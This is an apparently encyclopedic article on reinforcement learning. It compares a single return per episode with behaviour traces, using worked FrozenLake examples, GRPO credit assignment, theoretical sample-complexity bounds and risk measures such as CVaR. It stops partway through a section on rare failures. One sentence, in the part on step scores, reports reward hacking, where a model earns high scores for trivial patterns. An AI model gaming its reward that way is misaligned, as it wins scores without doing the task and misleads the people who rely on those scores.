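# Behaviour traces versus a single reward in reinforcement learning: what one number per episode leaves out

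## What an episode contains and what its return keeps

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act to collect reward. The agent acts on an environment, such as a game, a simulated robot or a web browser. At each step, the agent observes the environment's state and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and produces a number, the reward. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called a policy, which may be a lookup table, a short program or a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. Learning means changing the policy so that the agent collects more reward.

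An episode can last hundreds of steps, yet the learner often receives a single number for it, or for a whole batch of episodes. That number is enough to rank two policies but much less useful for working out what to change, because quite different behaviour can produce the same value. Researchers have therefore tried giving learners more detailed evidence, such as counts of successes, scores for separate steps, written criticism and complete logs.

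FrozenLake, a small test task from the Gymnasium software library, has few enough parts to show the problem whole. By the rules in Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake*, an agent starts in one corner of a four-by-four grid and tries to reach the goal in the opposite corner without stepping into a hole. With the squares numbered row by row, the map looks like this:

```
 0 start    1          2          3
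 4          5 hole     6          7 hole
 8          9         10         11 hole
12 hole    13         14         15 goal
```

The actions are left, down, right and up. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and every other step earns 0. A run ends at the goal, in a hole, or after 100 steps. By default the ice is slippery, so the agent moves in its chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise slides to one side. A setting turns the slipping off.

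An episode, or rollout, is one complete run of a policy. Its trace, which many papers call a "trajectory", is the full record, in order, of its states or observations, actions and any rewards. On ice that is not slippery, an agent that goes down, down, right, down, right, right passes through squares 0, 4, 8, 9, 13, 14 and 15. The trace lists those seven states, the six actions, and the rewards 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1.

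### Summing, then averaging

The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, here 1. (Many definitions shrink later rewards by a discount factor; setting that factor to 1 gives the plain sum.) Summing discards the states, the actions and the separate rewards. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, point out that a learner cannot in general recover the individual rewards from their total. On FrozenLake, losing the separate rewards matters little, since only the last reward can differ from 0. Losing the states and actions matters more, because a three-step walk into a hole and a hundred steps of wandering both have a return of 0.

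Chance enters through the ice, and sometimes through the policy itself, so one episode is a poor guide to how good a policy is. Evaluators run it several times and average the returns. For $K$ rollouts with traces $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_K$ and returns $R(\tau_i)$, the mean return is

$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} R(\tau_i).$$

It estimates the expected return, which is the average return over all the episodes the policy could produce, weighted by their probability. Most methods try to maximise the expected return.

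Averaging returns across runs removes differences between them that summing the rewards within each run preserves. FrozenLake returns are 0 or 1 by default, so a mean of 0.45 over 20 rollouts can only come from nine successes and eleven failures. If the reward for falling into a hole is set to −10, as the environment's options allow, nineteen crossings and one fall also average (19 − 10)/20 = 0.45. A policy that crosses nine times and runs out of time in the other eleven episodes has the same mean. The mean therefore doesn't distinguish a policy that rarely fails but incurs a large penalty when it does from one that fails more often than not.

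Efroni and colleagues use an identity that expresses both reductions in one formula. The expected return is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of how often the policy takes that action in that state times the average reward for doing so. Behaviour with zero average reward therefore adds nothing to the total. Under FrozenLake's ordinary rewards, only square 14, the one safe neighbour of the goal, has a non-zero term, so what the agent does elsewhere affects the return only by changing how often it reaches square 14.

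The use of a single number has a theoretical basis in the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which Taha dates to 2004 in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. It holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". The cumulative sum adds up the signal over steps and the expected value averages over episodes, so the hypothesis includes both reductions. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) add a practical reason in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*: when Sutton proposed the hypothesis, reinforcement learning algorithms could not use any other form of feedback.

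*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts the reward hypothesis among the field's dogmas, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) specifies the requirements that goals must meet for it to hold. Both papers address what an agent should maximise. That is a separate question from what evidence a learner should have while it tries to do so, and someone who fully accepts the hypothesis can still want to know which square the agent fell from.

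### Three policies that score 0.45

In *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization*, Abu Hara, Murarri and Zito (2026) present R2PO, a method in which a language model revises policies after reading evidence from their traces. They ask whether a score of 0.45 reflects a loop, an early fall, or one catastrophe among many good runs. We can work through a version of this question by hand in FrozenLake with slipping turned off. Three policies that sometimes choose at random might each succeed in nine of 20 rollouts, always by the six-step route above.

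In its other eleven episodes, the circling policy first moves right to square 1, then alternates between squares 2 and 1 until the hundredth step. The falling policy always starts by moving down twice, to square 8. In eleven episodes it then moves down again, into the hole at square 12, on the third step. The mixed policy circles in six episodes and ends in the hole in five.

One correction makes the agent go down from square 2, after which it reaches the goal through squares 6, 10 and 14, assuming the policies already act sensibly there. The other makes the agent always go right from square 8.

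| Policy | Time-outs | Falls | Score | Score with "down from 2" | Score with "right from 8" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circling | 11 | 0 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Falling | 0 | 11 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Mixed | 6 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

Each correction completely fixes one policy and does nothing for another, and the mixed policy needs both. The figure 0.45 doesn't indicate which correction is needed, an instance of what some researchers call feedback aliasing. If the ice were slippery, the agent could also choose well and fail because it slid, and its policy may then need no correction.

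### Learners that hold the trace and learners that do not

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions in an episode caused its result. How hard this is depends on what information the learner has besides the episode's return.

A policy-gradient method has a good deal. It makes actions that the policy has just taken more or less probable, and to do that it must know what the actions were and in which states the agent took them. What it may lack is a separate evaluation of each one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common way of training language models, runs one task several times and compares the returns. In the form that *DRACO* (2026) sets out, rollout $i$ with return $R_i$ gets the score

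$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's returns. This score serves as the advantage, which properly means how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same situation. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that when the only reward comes at the end, GRPO gives the same advantage to every token of a rollout, a token being the word or piece of a word that a language model produces in one step. The decisive step and the filler get equal credit.

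This is less of a problem on a small task than it sounds. Across the falling policy's 20 rollouts, the mean reward is 0.45 and the standard deviation is about 0.50, so GRPO gives every action in a success about +1.11 and every action in a failure about −0.90. The opening move down occurs in all 20 episodes, and its nine positive and eleven negative scores cancel because the advantages in a group always sum to zero. The move down from square 8 occurs only in failures and gets a total of about −9.95, while the move right from the same square gets about +9.95. Comparing the episodes therefore identifies the mistake at the third step, although no one marked that step as bad.

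With the circling policy, every one of the hundred moves in a failed episode gets −0.90, including the harmless ones. Going left from square 2 becomes less probable, but no rollout contains the better move, down, so nothing in the returns identifies it as better. The opening move to the right also becomes less probable, which happens to raise the score.

This helps little with long texts. Mishra and colleagues treat the state of a language model as the prompt plus everything it has written so far, so two rollouts share a state only until their first differing token, and no exact cancellation can occur after that. Zhang's (2026) survey of credit assignment for language models, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, describes agents that run for 10 to 100 or more turns and routinely 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. If such an agent makes one wrong tool call at turn 3 and the task fails, dozens of correct later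 actions receive the same penalty as the mistake.

A black-box optimiser receives only the policy and its return. *Privacy-Preserving Prompted Policy Search for Robotic Control* (2026) describes one such method, the basic form of Prompted Policy Search, in which a language model reads a list of earlier policy parameters with the reward each one earned, then proposes new parameters. Abu Hara and colleagues' prompt for this kind of search presents the task as maximising a mathematical function and does not mention an agent. A FrozenLake policy in table form has 16 entries with four possible actions each, so there are 48 ways to change one entry, and testing each change over 20 rollouts takes 960 episodes. Fifteen of these changes have no effect because they apply to the holes and the goal, where the episode is already over, but a black-box optimiser has no information that would rule them out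 in advance.

The policy-gradient learner therefore loses less information, but it doesn't necessarily learn better. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, trained language models with a black-box method that adds random noise to all of a model's parameters, scores each altered copy, and moves the parameters towards the copies that scored well. With 30 copies per round, it beat GRPO on all seven models they tried at Countdown, a puzzle about building an arithmetic expression that equals a target number. On one three-billion-parameter model, it reached 60.5% accuracy, compared with 32.5% for GRPO. Each altered copy answered deterministically, so differences in score came from the parameters and not from random word choice. A less noisy score can make up for a missing trace, at least on a task with short answers that a program can check.

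### Fuller feedback, from counts to raw traces

With return-only feedback, the learner gets the return or the mean return and no other evaluation of the behaviour. Trace feedback adds evidence about the behaviour itself, with varying detail.

Summary statistics are the most compact form of behaviour trace. Mean episode length alone separates the three policies above: 57.7 steps for the circling policy, 4.35 for the falling one and 33.45 for the mixed one. In a real case, Abu Hara and colleagues logged a policy on slippery ice that scored 0.45, with nine successes in 20 episodes. Its episodes averaged 31 steps, and the longest took 100. The shortest took 8, so none ended on the third step. Given that minimum and the mean, at most five of the eleven failures can have been 100-step time-outs. At least six were therefore falls, though the statistics don't show where the agent fell.

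Step scores attach a number to each action. This is usually called process supervision, while outcome supervision gives the whole episode one score. A competent scorer would mark down the falling policy's third move immediately. The loop is harder to catch because neither of its two moves looks bad alone. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection*, a survey of training environments, report that step scores give more detailed guidance than outcome scores but are open to reward hacking, where a model earns high scores for trivial patterns. They also describe splitting one overall score into several, such as correctness and format, or into a checklist written for the particular task, which adds detail without scoring every step.

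A written critique can identify a fault and suggest a fix, as in "the agent moves back and forth between squares 1 and 2; send it down from square 2". Turning the critique into a number loses this information. In an example from Luo and colleagues, a response that is redundant but correct and one that is compact but full of typos may both receive a reward of 0.8.

An image can show a pattern across many steps at a glance. For the circling policy, a picture of the grid with each square shaded by its number of visits would have two dark squares. Raw traces contain every step, so they can be long. The circling policy's 20 rollouts total 1,154 steps, nearly all of them the same two moves, compared with 87 for the falling policy.

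Counts and traces record what happened, but step scores and critiques are judgements by a person or a model and can be mistaken, so more detailed feedback is not necessarily more reliable.

Readers who go on to the theory may be misled by the term "trajectory feedback", which Efroni and colleagues use for one summed score for the whole episode, nearly the opposite of trace feedback. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) still uses the term this way. It cuts an episode into equal segments and scores each one, so a single segment gives "trajectory feedback", and as many segments as steps gives the classic setting with a reward for every action. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) uses a plainer name for a similar arrangement, in which the learner gets one label, good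 or bad, at the end. In Efroni and colleagues' setting, the learner still observes every state and action, as GRPO does but a black-box optimiser does not.

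## What the mathematics says about one score per episode

A return discards information about an episode, and several recent papers calculate how much that matters. Some prove that a learner that gets one score per episode needs only moderately more data than a learner that gets a reward after every action, while others prove that it can need exponentially more. These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about what the learner sees besides the score and what it has to find out.

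### The error that remains when only the return is known

Suppose a learner wants to estimate the advantage $A$ of one action in an episode, and may use only the episode's return $G$. Whatever method it follows amounts to a function $\phi$ that turns a return into an estimate. Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *ECHO*, prove that the smallest achievable expected squared error is

$$\inf_{\phi}\, \mathbb{E}\big[(\phi(G) - A)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(A \mid G)\big].$$

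The right-hand side is the variance of the action's advantage within each group of episodes that have the same return, averaged over the groups. Because the episodes in a group have the same return, the learner must give them all the same estimate. The estimate with the smallest mean squared error is the mean of the group's advantages, and that error is their variance.

Two equally likely episodes can have the same return even if an action's advantage is +0.5 in one and −0.5 in the other. The best estimate of the advantage from the return alone is then 0, which gives a squared error of 0.25 in both episodes. More data wouldn't help, because this calculation already assumes the learner knows the probabilities exactly.

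This is a mathematical description of feedback aliasing. Nath and colleagues prove the result for agents that ask questions to uncover a hidden fact, but the variance argument applies to any task. The result motivates their method of scoring each turn separately, which raised success rates in their training runs.

The mixed policy on FrozenLake shows the same loss on a smaller scale. If we treat its observed frequencies as probabilities, it starts right and circles with probability 0.30, starts down and falls with probability 0.25, and starts down and succeeds with probability 0.45. Starting right never succeeds, so its advantage is −0.45. Starting down succeeds about 64% of the time (0.45/0.70), so its advantage is about +0.19. Every success starts down, so a return of 1 identifies the opening move, but a return of 0 leaves it uncertain because six in eleven failures start right and five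 start down. The best estimate of the opening move's advantage in a failed episode is therefore −0.16. Using this estimate penalises a good move in five of eleven failures and penalises a bad move too little in the other six.

A learner that also records the opening move can avoid this error. It averages the returns of all episodes that started with a move down, which gives 0.64, and subtracts the overall mean of 0.45 to get the correct advantage. Policy-gradient methods rely on the same averaging, and so did the comparison of rollouts that identified the falling policy's bad third move. Efroni and colleagues warn that the number of episodes this approach needs can grow exponentially with task length if good behaviour is hard to find by chance.

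Information theory offers another measure of what a score contains. The entropy of a pass/fail result with success probability $p$ is

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. At 45% success, each result carries about 0.99 bits, close to the maximum. At 1% it carries about 0.08 bits, because the learner could nearly always have predicted the failure.

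Suppose exactly one of the 48 single-entry changes to a FrozenLake policy is right, and each is equally likely. Identifying it takes $\log_2 48$, or about 5.6 bits, which requires at least six episodes at a 45% success rate and at least 70 at 1%. The true numbers are usually higher, because some of the entropy comes from luck, such as a slip on the ice. Even high-entropy results can lack the information the learner needs. All three policies that score 0.45 yield 0.99 bits per episode, but none of that information distinguishes circling from falling.

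### Solving for the step rewards

With the visited states and actions in view, a learner can sometimes work backwards from totals to the rewards of separate steps. Suppose three actions have unknown rewards $x$, $y$ and $z$, and three episodes each use two of them:

$$x + y = 3, \qquad y + z = 5, \qquad x + z = 4.$$

Adding the equations gives $2(x+y+z) = 12$, so the three rewards sum to 6. Subtracting each equation from that sum gives $z = 3$, $x = 1$ and $y = 2$. All three rewards can be recovered because the episodes overlap, even though no single episode's score is enough to determine any of them.

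Efroni and colleagues do this on a larger scale with least squares. Each episode becomes a row of counts showing how often the agent took each action in each state. The learner then finds the rewards whose predicted totals have the smallest squared error against the observed returns. A small penalty on large reward estimates keeps the solution unique. Random noise in the returns averages out as episodes accumulate.

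The method can't separate the effects of actions that always occur together. If every episode that includes $x$ also includes $y$, the data might give $x + y = 3$ and $x + y + z = 6$. Then $z = 3$, but $x$ and $y$ could be 1 and 2, 0 and 3, or any other pair that sums to 3. The penalty would split the total evenly, at about 1.5 each, but this split is only a convention. Collecting more episodes of the same kind doesn't help. The ambiguity only becomes a problem when a new policy takes one action without the other.

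A learner that chooses its own episodes can try to separate such actions. Efroni and colleagues therefore have it favour policies whose value is still uncertain. They measure its progress by regret, the total expected reward it loses during learning compared with following the best policy from the start. In their bounds, regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so four times as many episodes double the total regret and halve the average regret per episode. Their best bound for a known environment is for an algorithm that is computationally intractable. A version that chooses by random sampling runs efficiently, but its bound has an extra factor of $\sqrt{SA}$, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ here is the number of actions. For FrozenLake, with 16 squares and four actions, that factor is 8.

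Chatterji and colleagues obtain square-root regret from even less, a single good-or-bad label per episode. They describe each episode by numerical features and assume that the probability of a good label is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve, of a weighted sum of those features. The learner knows the features and fits the weights. They don't assume that the label reflects a sum of step rewards.

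Part of the regret bound that Chatterji and colleagues prove grows with the square root of a constant $\kappa$, the largest value of $1/(p(1-p))$ over the success probabilities $p$ that the model allows. This expression is about 4 at $p = 0.45$ and about 101 at $p = 0.01$. The curve is flat where success is very rare or nearly certain, so quite different weights predict almost the same labels there. Finding the policy to try next may also be computationally hard. They give an efficient algorithm only under further conditions, including that the features add up over steps and that some policy can explore each direction of the feature space.

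### Coverage and the price of longer episodes

Much practical data comes from episodes already recorded under another policy, so the learner can't run new ones to compare two actions. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask how much a learner loses in this offline setting if the records contain only each episode's total reward. Their procedure fits a reward function to the totals in one half of the records, uses that function to fill in the missing step rewards in the other half, and passes the result to any ordinary offline algorithm.

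The guarantee has three main conditions. The learner's set of candidate reward functions must include the true one (realisability). The state must contain everything from the past that affects the future (the Markov property). The recorded episodes must also cover what the new policy will do. Jia and colleagues measure coverage by a coefficient $C$. For each state and action, they divide how often the new policy reaches that state and takes that action by how often the recording policy did, and $C$ is the largest of these ratios. If both policies reach square 8 equally often, but the new policy always goes right there and the recording policy did so one time in ten, the ratio for going right from square 8 is 10.

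With $n$ recorded episodes of length $H$ and returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the error in a policy's estimated value is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most a constant times

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. Keeping this bound fixed requires $n$ to grow with $H^3$, so episodes twice as long require eight times as many records. That is a substantial price, but it's polynomial and not exponential.

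The result is surprising because errors can cancel within a total. A fitted reward function might be 2 too high before some square and 2 too low after it, and still predict every recorded return. Jia and colleagues show that this does little damage if the recording policy visited the square often. Those episodes combine various beginnings with various endings. If the error before the square differed between beginnings, some combinations would have had wrong totals, so the error must be nearly the same for every beginning, and likewise for every ending. A new policy that passes through often-visited squares recombines the same parts, so its predicted total is nearly right too.

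Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, find the exact rate, up to logarithmic factors, at which the number of episodes needed grows with episode length $H$. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so returns run up to $H$. Their algorithm needs on the order of $CH^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy's value, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case. (With returns rescaled to between 0 and 1, this becomes $H^2/\varepsilon^2$, an improvement on the $H^3$ above.) The known minimum with step rewards is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. If learners with step rewards can reach that minimum, learners with only totals need about $H$ times as many episodes, or roughly 100 times as many for a task of 100 steps.

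Ren and Xie's hard case has one state per step, two actions, no randomness in the moves, and a coverage coefficient of at most 2, so the difficulty comes from the label alone. Their model allows very noisy labels, including one that is always either 0 or $H$ and has the right average. They also show that a learner can use comparisons of which of two episodes is better instead of scores and keep the same leading dependence on episode length, apart from constants that depend on how reliable the comparisons are.

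In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for learners that collect their own episodes. Their algorithm needs on the order of $C_{\mathrm{cov}}H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes when returns are between 0 and 1. Here $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ measures how well a single fixed mixture of states and actions could cover all the policies under consideration. This is within about a factor of $H$ of the number of episodes a comparable algorithm needs with step rewards.

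The coverage condition is a serious restriction for language models. Suppose a recording policy chooses evenly between two actions at each of 20 steps, and a new policy always takes the first. If the state is just the step number, every ratio is 2. If the state includes all the earlier choices, the recording policy reaches the new policy's final state only about once in 500,000 episodes, and the largest ratio is $2^{20}$, or about a million. Jia and colleagues point out that language models are usually described in this second way, with the whole text so far as the state. Their guarantee then loses its advantage over older bounds that require coverage of complete episodes.

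### Tasks that need exponentially many episodes

In many tasks, one mistake makes the whole attempt fail. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of a 100-step process where each step is correct with probability 0.99. On average 99 steps are correct, but all 100 are correct only 37% of the time. If the score is 1 when every step succeeds and 0 otherwise, it is the product of the step results rather than their sum, so the overlap method no longer applies.

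Ren and Xie prove that an offline learner may then need on the order of $2^H$ episodes, even with deterministic moves and a coverage coefficient of at most 2. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two actions each, only one of them correct, and the learner has records from a policy that chooses at random. About one episode in a million earns a 1, and the learner can infer almost nothing from the zeros. By Ren and Xie's bound, it needs at least $2^{18}$, or about 262,000, episodes to bring the expected shortfall below 1/8. If a grader marked each step separately, one episode would be enough, because wherever the grader marked an action wrong, the other must be right.

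Such gaps can also arise in short tasks. Chen and colleagues construct two-step tasks in which the reward depends on $d$ unknown numbers. A learner that sees the reward for each step needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, while one that sees only the total needs a number that grows exponentially with $d$. The separate rewards have a simple structure that the learner can fit piece by piece, but adding them together hides it and leaves a search problem that other researchers had already proved hard.

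Emadi considers a different question, which is whether final outcomes can reveal that an early step went wrong. Each later step blurs the evidence, because good and bad intermediate states can lead to the same next state. The measure of evidence is the $\chi^2$-divergence. For two success probabilities $p_0$ and $p_1$, it equals $(p_0-p_1)^2/(p_1(1-p_1))$. If every later step preserves at most a fraction $\eta$ of the divergence, and the two hypotheses about step $t$ start with a divergence of $\Delta^2$, a test based on outcome labels needs at least

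$$n \ge \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{\,H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

episodes, where $\epsilon$ is the sum of the probabilities of the two possible mistakes. (The formula applies while $\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2$ is at most 1.)

Suppose a process is in either a good or a bad condition, switches between them with probability 0.1 at each step, and succeeds if it ends in the good one. This gives $\eta = 0.64$. If an early step leaves the process in the good condition either 75% or 50% of the time, the success rates thirty steps later are 50.03% and 50%, respectively. By the bound, telling these two cases apart with a total error of 10% takes at least about 2.1 million outcome labels.

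Solving the formula for distance gives what Emadi calls the critical horizon, the greatest distance from the end of an episode at which a given amount of data could still be enough. With a million episodes and $\Delta^2 = 0.1$, it is about 110 steps if $\eta = 0.9$ and about 32 if $\eta = 0.7$. Doubling the number of episodes adds fewer than seven steps when $\eta = 0.9$.

Running more rollouts from each starting point adds less information if their outcomes are correlated. Emadi calculates that $W$ rollouts with correlation $\rho$ are worth $W/(1+(W-1)\rho)$ independent ones, which can never exceed $1/\rho$. At $\rho = 0.2$, 500 rollouts are worth about five. This limit applies to estimates for a whole population of starting points, but independently sampled rollouts from a single starting point continue to add information about its success rate.

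Intermediate checks are much more effective because evidence about a step only has to last until the next check. In the two-condition process, one check halfway through the thirty steps reduces the minimum number of episodes from 2.1 million to about 2,600. Emadi proves that evenly spaced checks are best when every step blurs the evidence equally. Keeping the data requirement polynomial in a task of $H$ steps requires on the order of $H/\log H$ checks, so the number of checks must grow almost as fast as the number of steps.

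### Why the results are compatible

The bounds from Nath and colleagues and from Emadi apply to estimates that use only returns or outcome labels. The positive results also use the visited states. In the two-condition process, a learner that can see the condition after the early step needs only a few dozen episodes to tell 75% from 50%. It can also learn which condition is better, because the last step shows that "good" leads to success and the recorded moves show that the process usually stays in its current condition. The learner never has to detect a difference of 0.03 percentage points in the success rate.

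Emadi attributes the difference from Jia and colleagues' result to coverage, which becomes exponentially poor in the long processes Emadi has in mind. Coverage does become this poor in language models that treat the whole text as the state. But the lower bound for label-only tests also holds in the two-condition process, where coverage is good, so the restriction on what the test may use matters independently of coverage. Visible states help only if the learner can recognise them when they recur. A language model's partial solution is readable, but it may be new to the learner, and nothing in it shows whether the reasoning is valid.

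The theorems also differ in their goals. Jia and colleagues seek a policy with nearly the best return, while Emadi seeks to judge one particular step. When an early mistake can't be detected from outcome labels, it has little effect on the success rate under current behaviour. At the critical horizon for a million episodes, it changes that rate by at most about 0.05 percentage points. A learner could ignore the mistake and still be close to optimal, as long as later behaviour doesn't change.

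However, the early step can become decisive if later behaviour improves. In the 20-step task where every action must be correct, a correct first action raises a random policy's chance of success from zero to about one in 500,000. For a policy that gets the other 19 steps right, it raises the chance from zero to 100%. Records of random behaviour therefore contain almost no evidence about the first action, even though it can decide the outcome once the policy has learned the other steps.

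### Behaviour that the reward ignores

All these theorems assume a given reward and concern how quickly a learner can maximise it. They don't help with a fault that the reward doesn't penalise. On ice that isn't slippery, an agent could move right to square 2, make 20 moves back and forth between squares 2 and 1, and then go through squares 6, 10 and 14 to the goal. This takes 26 steps instead of six, but the return is still 1. Least squares would correctly assign a reward of 0 to each wasted move, and more episodes would only make that estimate more precise.

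A penalty of 0.01 per step would lower the looping episode's return to 0.74 and the direct one's to 0.94. The loop would then affect the score, but someone has to think of the penalty first, perhaps after reading a trace.

Step rewards don't necessarily expose the loop either. Jia, Ren, Chen and their colleagues define process supervision as giving the learner the environment's own reward after each action. On FrozenLake those rewards give no information beyond the return, so the extra factor of $H$ doesn't arise. When step scores help on a task like this, a person or a model has supplied a judgement that the environment's reward did not contain. Jia and colleagues prove that using the advantages of any fixed policy as step rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, so this kind of added score is safe in principle. Using the expected return after each action, without subtracting the average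 for the state, can lead to a worse policy.

### From a bound to a working learner

These results describe growth rates and leave out constant factors, so an extra factor of $H$ doesn't predict how many episodes a particular system will need. The lower bounds concern the hardest tasks in a class, and a real task may be much easier. The upper bounds depend on conditions that are hard to check, such as whether the true reward function is among the candidates. Emadi's critical horizon depends on $\eta$, which someone would have to estimate for each process.

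The algorithms in the proofs also differ from those in common use. Chen and colleagues' general method searches for a reward function and a value function together, which they acknowledge is computationally inefficient. They show that a simpler procedure, which fits the rewards first and explores afterwards, can get stuck and never collect the data it needs. A guarantee that some algorithm can learn from totals therefore doesn't apply to GRPO, which fits no reward function. Jia and colleagues suggest that any gap between outcome and process supervision in practice probably comes from limitations of the algorithms. That is plausible where their coverage condition holds, but the usual way of training language models token by token doesn't satisfy it in any useful form.

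The learners in these proofs start with a set of candidate functions and must get everything else from data. A language model that reads a trace has already learned from other text that pacing between two squares is usually a fault, so it may propose the right correction after one episode. It may also mistake a harmless detour for the cause of a failure. The bounds don't cover a learner with such prior knowledge, so they can't be used to predict how much it would gain from a trace.

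## Estimating rare failures and spread from a sample of rollouts

The theorems above mostly use expected return to measure how good a policy is, which can hide a rare disaster, as in the FrozenLake example with a penalty of −10. Suppose one policy gets a return of 1 in 95% of episodes and −9 in the other 5%, while a second gets 0.5 every time. Both have an expected return of 0.5, even though only the first has disasters.

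A learner can keep statistics other than the average, but it has to estimate them from a limited number of rollouts. A disaster that didn't happen in those rollouts is missing from both the traces and the returns.

### Statistics that separate equal means

The variance is the average squared distance of a return $R$ from the mean $\mu$, or $\mathbb{E}[(R-\mu)^2]$, and the standard deviation is its square root. The standard deviation is about 2.18 for the risky policy and 0 for the steady one. However, the standard deviation doesn't distinguish returns above the mean from returns below it. A third policy that returns 10 in one episode out of twenty and 0 in the rest has the same mean and standard deviation as the risky policy, although its return is never negative.

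Quantiles describe particular points of the distribution. The $\alpha$-quantile is the smallest value $q$ such that at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the returns are no greater than $q$. The median is the 0.5-quantile. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, averages the returns in the lower tail. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, define it as

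$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \mathbb{E}\big[R \mid R \le q_\alpha\big],$$

where $q_\alpha$ is the $\alpha$-quantile. With $\alpha = 0.05$, this is the average of the worst 5% of episodes.

| Policy | Mean | Standard deviation | Median | Worst-5% average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky: usually 1, rarely −9 | 0.5 | 2.18 | 1 | −9 |
| Steady: always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lucky: usually 0, rarely 10 | 0.5 | 2.18 | 0 | 0 |

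The risky policy ranks first by median and last by CVaR. CVaR also depends on the choice of $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.10$, the risky policy's quantile is 1, so every return meets the condition and the formula gives the ordinary mean. The usual remedy is to average exactly the worst tenth of the distribution. Half of that tenth is at −9 and half is at 1, so the average is −4.

Chan and colleagues measure spread by the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, because a few outliers don't distort it. For the same reason, it is 0 for all three policies here. They pair it with CVaR to cover the tail. Ranking policies by mean reward can also give the opposite order from ranking them by success rate. In a comparison described later, lunar-lander programs succeed more often than a neural policy with a higher mean reward.

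### Learning the distribution of returns

Many reinforcement learning methods estimate the expected return that follows each action in each state. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the whole distribution instead, using the equation

$$Z(x,a) \overset{D}{=} R(x,a) + \gamma Z(X',A').$$

Here $Z(x,a)$ is the random return after action $a$ in state $x$, $X'$ and $A'$ are the next state and action, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and the $D$ means both sides have the same distribution. The learner scales its estimated distribution for the next step by $\gamma$ and shifts it by the reward. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) represents the distribution by its quantiles.

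An agent can learn the full distribution of returns and still ignore risk. In the method of Bellemare and colleagues, the agent picks the action with the highest mean. One of their examples offers a choice between a certain 0 and a gamble that pays $1+\epsilon$ or $-1+\epsilon$ with equal probability. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the agent takes the gamble for an average gain of 0.01, even though it has learned that half the outcomes are −0.99. The method greatly improved scores on Atari games, but *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that theoretical reasons for the gain were scarce and that most of the evidence came from deep networks. Those scores are not evidence that attention to risk helped, because the agent chose its actions by their mean.

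To make an agent avoid the tail, the learner has to maximise something other than the mean, such as CVaR. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method, RA-RLHF, that ranks a language model's sampled outputs by reward and updates the model on the low-reward ones. This uses little of the data, since with 20 rollouts and $\alpha = 0.05$ the tail is a single rollout. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) addresses the shortage of tail data with extreme value theory, which fits a curve to the large losses in the sample and extrapolates to larger ones. The extrapolation is reliable only if those larger losses follow the same pattern as the losses in the sample.

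None of these statistics shows how a failure happened. The circling, falling and mixed policies on FrozenLake each produced nine returns of 1 and eleven of 0, so every statistic that uses only the returns is identical for all three. A distributional learner keeps a separate return distribution for each state and action, so it could learn that moving down from square 8 always ends in a return of 0. But it needs the recorded states and actions to locate the failure, and it still can't distinguish a fall from a time-out, since both return 0.

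The same gap can appear in a system that does use traces. In R2PO, Abu Hara and colleagues give the critic the minimum, mean and maximum return, the failure rate and one full trace, from the rollout with the median return. They avoid showing the worst rollout because of salience bias, the tendency to treat one striking failure as typical. For the risky policy, this critic would receive −9 as the minimum return, but its only trace would come from a successful run.

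### What twenty rollouts can miss

If a policy fails with probability $p$, independently in each episode, the chance that $n$ rollouts contain no failure is $(1-p)^n$. Twenty rollouts, the number R2PO uses for each evaluation, contain no failure 36% of the time if $p$ is 5% and 82% of the time if $p$ is 1%.

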